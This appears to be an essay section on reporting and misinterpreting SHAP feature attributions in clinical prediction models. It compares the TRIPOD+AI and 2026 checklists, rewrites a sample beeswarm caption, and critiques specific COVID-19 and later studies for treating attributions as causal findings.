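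For COVID-19 triage, hospitals rarely had to choose between a reliable model and an understandable one. The PRIEST score, for patients who arrive at an emergency department with suspected COVID-19, is one of the seven new models that Wynants and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. It adds up points for vital signs, age, sex and how active the patient normally is. Its developers tested it on 9,118 patients from other British centres, where its C index was 0.80. Staff can see from the points why a patient's score is high, and they know how well the score predicted death or the need for organ support in similar patients.

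## What should a SHAP analysis report, and has practice changed?

How harshly to judge a SHAP chart from 2020 or 2021 depends partly on what the researchers could have read at the time. Most of the basic warnings had already been published, though in scattered places.

### Warnings in print by the end of 2021

| Year | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Westreich and Greenland | One regression rarely gives the causal effect of every variable in it |
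| 2018 | Hernán and colleagues | Predicting an outcome well doesn't tell anyone what an intervention would do |
| 2019 | Aas and colleagues | Kernel SHAP can go badly wrong when features depend on each other |
| 2019 | Janzing and colleagues | Conditional SHAP can credit features that the model ignores |
| 2019 | *The many Shapley values for model explanation* | The tree-based calculation has unclear assumptions about the data |
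| 2020 | Kumar and colleagues | Marginal and conditional SHAP both have serious faults as measures of importance |
| 2020 | Chen, Janizek and colleagues | Researchers must choose between describing the model and describing the data |
| 2020 | Heskes and colleagues | "Interventional" SHAP changes inputs, not patients |
| 2020 | Griffith and colleagues | Selective testing and hospital admission create false associations in COVID-19 data |
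| 2020 | Williamson and colleagues | Adjusted estimates for COVID-19 deaths are not causal effects |
| 2020 | Wynants and colleagues | Most COVID-19 prediction models are at high risk of bias |
| 2021 | Girardi and colleagues | Two COVID-19 models can predict equally well and rank features differently |
| 2021 | Liu and Ungar | Splitting one condition into several features hides its importance |

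The table leaves out the warning about causal interpretation in SHAP's documentation, because a live web page is hard to date. Other warnings came too late for the first COVID-19 studies. The experiments on the size of the background data appeared in 2022, Ter-Minassian and colleagues' account of SHAP in clinical research in 2023, Salih and colleagues' comparison of rankings in 2024, and the simulation by Carriero and colleagues in 2025. Teams that published in 2021 could not be expected to know about these, but those that published in 2024 or 2025 had less excuse.

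Early warnings about correlated features came mostly from machine-learning researchers, often in mathematical papers that a doctor on a COVID-19 team might never see. Those about causal claims came from epidemiologists, and two of them were about COVID-19 itself. A study that didn't name its value function in early 2020 is therefore easy to forgive, but one that presented an association among hospital patients as a cause in 2021 is much harder to excuse.

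Some advice at the time encouraged researchers to use explanations more. Giuste and colleagues, who searched for papers up to October 2021, offered "strong support for their increased use" if the aim was to bring models into clinics. The main reporting guideline for prediction models, TRIPOD, dated from 2015 and dealt mainly with regression. Its successor for machine learning was still in preparation when *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* came out in 2021. The finished guideline, TRIPOD+AI, followed in April 2024.

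### Seven things readers need to know

1. The model and the outcome: which version of the model the chart explains (for example, before or after recalibration), what it predicts and over what period.
2. The output scale: log-odds, probability or something else.
3. The value function and the software: marginal or conditional SHAP, the package, its version and the setting that determines the calculation.
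4. The background data: who these people are, how many there are and how the researchers chose them. The patients in the chart may be a different group.
5. Correlation: which of the leading features are strongly related, and which ones readers should consider together.
6. Stability: how often the leading features keep their rank and direction when the researchers refit the model on resampled patients.
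7. Limits: which conclusions the values can't support, with the most tempting one named.

A small background sample could easily change the order of features with similar importance in a SHAP chart. Suppose diabetes adds 1 to the log-odds, with no interactions, and 10% of patients have it. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.18 if exactly 10% of the background has diabetes. But 100 randomly chosen background patients will usually include between 5 and 16 with diabetes, which gives a mean between 0.14 and 0.23. With 1,000 patients, the range narrows to between about 0.17 and 0.20.

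For the sixth item, the researchers draw a new sample of patients from their own data, allowing repeats, and train a new model on it, perhaps 200 times. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) suggest repeating the SHAP analysis over 1,000 such samples or with several random seeds. A new seed for the SHAP calculation may change which background patients or coalitions the software draws, but the model stays the same, so the ranking can look stable even if another sample of patients would have produced a quite different model. Refitting is slower, but it tests whether the ranking holds across samples, which is what readers want to know.

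### What TRIPOD+AI and the 2026 checklist leave out

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 main items, which it describes as minimum reporting recommendations, not as a tool for judging a model's quality. The list was developed from 65 candidate items through two expert surveys (200 people completed the second) and a consensus meeting. No item covers SHAP, feature importance or any other kind of explanation, even in the more detailed *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024).

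The July 2026 checklist deals only with explanations. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose ten items for any method that splits a prediction into contributions from its inputs. They present the checklist as their own proposal, not a standard the field has agreed on. The table compares both lists with the seven items above and with two questions about the model itself.

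| Information | TRIPOD+AI | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|
| Model and outcome | Yes, but not which model a chart explains | Yes |
| Output scale | For predictions, not for SHAP values | Yes |
| Value function and software | Software versions only | Value function, but not software version |
| Background data | No | Yes |
| Correlation among features | No | Only as one of several known problems to mention |
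| Stability across refits | For the model, if the researchers tested it | No |
| What the values don't show | A general warning against overinterpretation | Only as one of several known problems to mention |
| When and how staff measured each feature | Yes | No |
| Validation | Yes | No |

A study could therefore follow TRIPOD+AI completely and still print a beeswarm plot with no units, or follow the 2026 checklist completely and still explain a model that predicts no better than chance. TRIPOD+AI is better at catching the worst faults in the COVID-19 studies. Under its expanded checklist, researchers should measure each feature no later than when someone would use the model. Smith and Alvarez's triage model fails that test because it relied on the length of the hospital stay.

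Two items in the 2026 checklist also suit COVID-19 models poorly. One requires a check such as comparing the explanation with one from a model with random weights, a test that makes more sense for neural networks than for boosted trees. The other requires a measure of how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A yes-or-no input such as a diagnosis can't change slightly, and a tree's output either stays the same or jumps.

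Filling in a checklist doesn't guarantee that the answers are right. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with TreeSHAP on a credit model, using 1,000 background records. They report no sampling error, although a different sample of 1,000 would give slightly different values. They also write that marginal SHAP gives two correlated features, income and debt-to-income ratio, too little credit for their joint effect. This isn't true if the model simply adds the effects of the two features, because their marginal SHAP values then add up to exactly what the pair contributes.

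Researchers can also misstate what a guideline contains. Zhang, Xu and Smith state that item 12e of TRIPOD+AI requires transparent explanation, but the item concerns the measures and plots used to evaluate performance, such as calibration curves. A team relying on their advice could wrongly believe that adding a SHAP chart satisfies item 12e.

They also recommend rejecting a model if its key explanations depend mainly on features without a plausible mechanism. This would be somewhat useful as a prompt to check the data for errors. It is too strict as a rule for rejecting models, because Carriero and colleagues showed that a sound prediction model can use features in medically surprising ways. It is also too lenient, since a feature with a plausible mechanism may still be a proxy for something else.

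### A caption, before and after

An invented caption for a beeswarm plot shows what the seven items look like in practice. The poor version resembles many published ones:

> In a SHAP analysis of risk factors for COVID-19 death, age, C-reactive protein and ferritin had the greatest impact on mortality. High values (red) increase the risk of death, and low values (blue) reduce it.

A reader can't tell which model this describes, who the patients are or what the horizontal axis measures. "Impact on mortality" should be impact on the prediction. "Protective" is wrong even as a description of the model, because a blue dot to the left of zero only means that the low value made this patient's prediction lower than it would otherwise have been, counting from the average. A sounder version would be:

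> This chart shows SHAP values for the final XGBoost model of death within 28 days of admission. Each dot is one of 600 patients whose data did not train the model. Values are in log-odds, measured from the average prediction for 500 randomly chosen training patients (base value −2.1). They were calculated using TreeSHAP with background data (marginal SHAP) in shap version 0.46. Blood results are the first from each patient's first 24 hours in hospital, and grey dots mark missing results. Older age and higher C-reactive protein raised the predicted risk for most patients. C-reactive protein and ferritin are strongly correlated (0.8), and C-reactive protein ranked higher in only 120 of 200 refits, so their order is uncertain. The chart does not show that lowering either marker would prevent deaths.

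This is long, and some journals would cut it. The software version and the choice of background patients could move to the methods section. The outcome, the scale and the last two sentences should stay, because people copy charts into slides without the methods.

The second caption would still be true if the model's AUROC were 0.55, so the performance figures should appear near the chart.

### How often do researchers misuse SHAP?

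No survey in this literature counts how often COVID-19 studies misread SHAP values. The closest evidence comes from other fields or concerns other faults.

The largest count, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), covers 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, another method for explaining single predictions. Nearly all of them (97.8%) interpreted the size of the attributions, and 75.4% interpreted their direction. The reviewers classed the interpretations in about 77 papers (42.5%) as problematic, mainly because researchers treated explanations of a model as findings about the data. Medical journals may do better, because their peer reviewers know more about confounding, or worse, because their authors are under more pressure to name risk factors.

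*CLE-SH* (2024) reports that 81.8% of the medical papers surveyed had no SHAP dependence plot. Their readers saw which features mattered but not how the prediction changed with the features' values, though leaving out the plot isn't a mistake. Among papers whose summary plot showed only some of the features, just 15% had used a feature selection method, so many of the others probably cut the list at a convenient length. Only one paper applied statistics to its SHAP values, and it wasn't to check them. This is the survey's most worrying finding, because it suggests that hardly anyone had tested whether a published ranking would hold up in a new sample.

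A review of models for patients with sepsis in intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found 64 studies that used explanation methods, most often SHAP. These studies usually gave one feature ranking for the whole model, and few connected it to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or what clinicians did.

### Careless and careful wording in 2025 and 2026

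*Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* (Treister-Goltzman, 2025) makes one of the boldest recent claims about SHAP, that the study's importance ranking was "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity". The study used 33 features of 35 cities over 13 years to predict the share of babies born underweight. Many of the features, such as poverty and crime, were likely to be correlated. The article argues that the ranking was still reliable because SHAP averages over every order in which features can join the model, and because SHAP values add up to the prediction.

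Neither property supports this. SHAP splits the credit between correlated features by averaging over the orders, but that doesn't make the split meaningful. Any split that adds up to the right total would satisfy the second property. The study's results are also evidence against this. The four best models had similar accuracy, but only one feature, the rate of chlamydia infection, was influential in all of them.

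The study kept all the records from each city together when it split the data, an important precaution for models of countries and districts. But it then uses the ranking to propose interventions, including chlamydia screening, cash transfers to encourage prenatal visits and less racial segregation. Some of these may be good ideas, and the article cites other research on several of the factors, but the SHAP values add no support for them.

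Another example is *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters*, which calls SHAP the "most theoretically rigorous" interpretability tool. SHAP's theorem is rigorous, but it doesn't determine which value function to use.

Several recent articles are much more careful about interpreting SHAP values. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, predicted calcium deposits in the heart's arteries among 4,465 people aged 35 to 45. They warn in the caption of their beeswarm plot that positive SHAP values don't imply causal effects and that correlations between features can influence SHAP values. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, explains that a high SHAP ranking for embryo quality isn't evidence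 that changing it would change the chance of a live birth.

The best description of a SHAP calculation is in *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of septic shock. The researchers name the software package, state that they used an approximate version of Kernel SHAP, and give the random seed (20260616). They used 100 training patients as the background and explained 300 others. They also warn that SHAP can spread credit among correlated features. Only the scale of the SHAP values is unclear. The researchers write that positive values contribute to "a higher predicted probability", which is true whether the values are in probability or log-odds.

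These examples don't show whether practice has changed, because careful and careless articles can be found in any year. None of them is about COVID-19, either. Measuring a trend would require random samples of SHAP studies from, say, 2021 and 2026, and reviewers who judged both by the same rules without knowing the year. If 42% of the earlier studies misread their SHAP values and the true rate had fallen to 30%, the reviewers would need about 250 studies from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

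### Does a disclaimer change the conclusions?

A sentence saying that SHAP values aren't causal is easy to add, so it is weak evidence that researchers took the point seriously. A better test is whether their recommendations would still make sense if the top-ranked features were only markers of something else.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fail this test in *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*. They predicted which of 829 patients with a bacterial liver abscess would have another. They write that they "strictly distinguished" statistical associations from causal plausibility, yet they also say that diabetes and cancer "indirectly increase the recurrence risk" by weakening the immune system. This may well be true, but their model provides no evidence for it.

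The caption of one of the article's SHAP plots describes each dot as "a single child", although the study excluded everyone under 18. The article also describes the online calculator as predicting functional outcomes at discharge, but the model predicts recurrence. These phrases may have come from earlier papers or a template, and if so, the disclaimer may have too.

The most practical problem is a threshold that would label most patients who never had another abscess as high-risk. SHAP values rose quickly once procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, exceeded 2.0 ng/mL, and the researchers give this level as an example of a high-risk patient. But the median among patients without a recurrence was 2.55 in the training data and 3.8 in the test data, and at the third hospital more than three quarters of them were above 2.0. A warning about causation would not prevent this mislabeling.

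The COVID-19 studies by Wong and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues had the same gap between caveat and conclusion.

Li and colleagues do better, because their conclusions need no causal claim. They propose using the model, once it has been validated in other hospitals, to decide who might benefit from lifestyle advice or further assessment. They present biological mechanisms as hypotheses. But their general caveat doesn't explain why pulse ranked fourth by SHAP, above diastolic blood pressure. The median pulse in the training data was 79 for people with calcium deposits and 80 for people without, while diastolic pressure differed clearly, at 88 and 77.

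There are at least two possible reasons for this. Of the people with deposits, 87% were men, and women tend to have a faster pulse, so a faster pulse may be a sign of risk once the model accounts for sex. Or the model may have used pulse to correct for overlapping blood pressure features, in which case its rank depends on which of those features the researchers included. Analyzing men and women separately, and refitting the model without some of the blood pressure features, would help show which explanation is right. A caveat about pulse would have told readers more than the general one, and might have led the researchers to run those checks.
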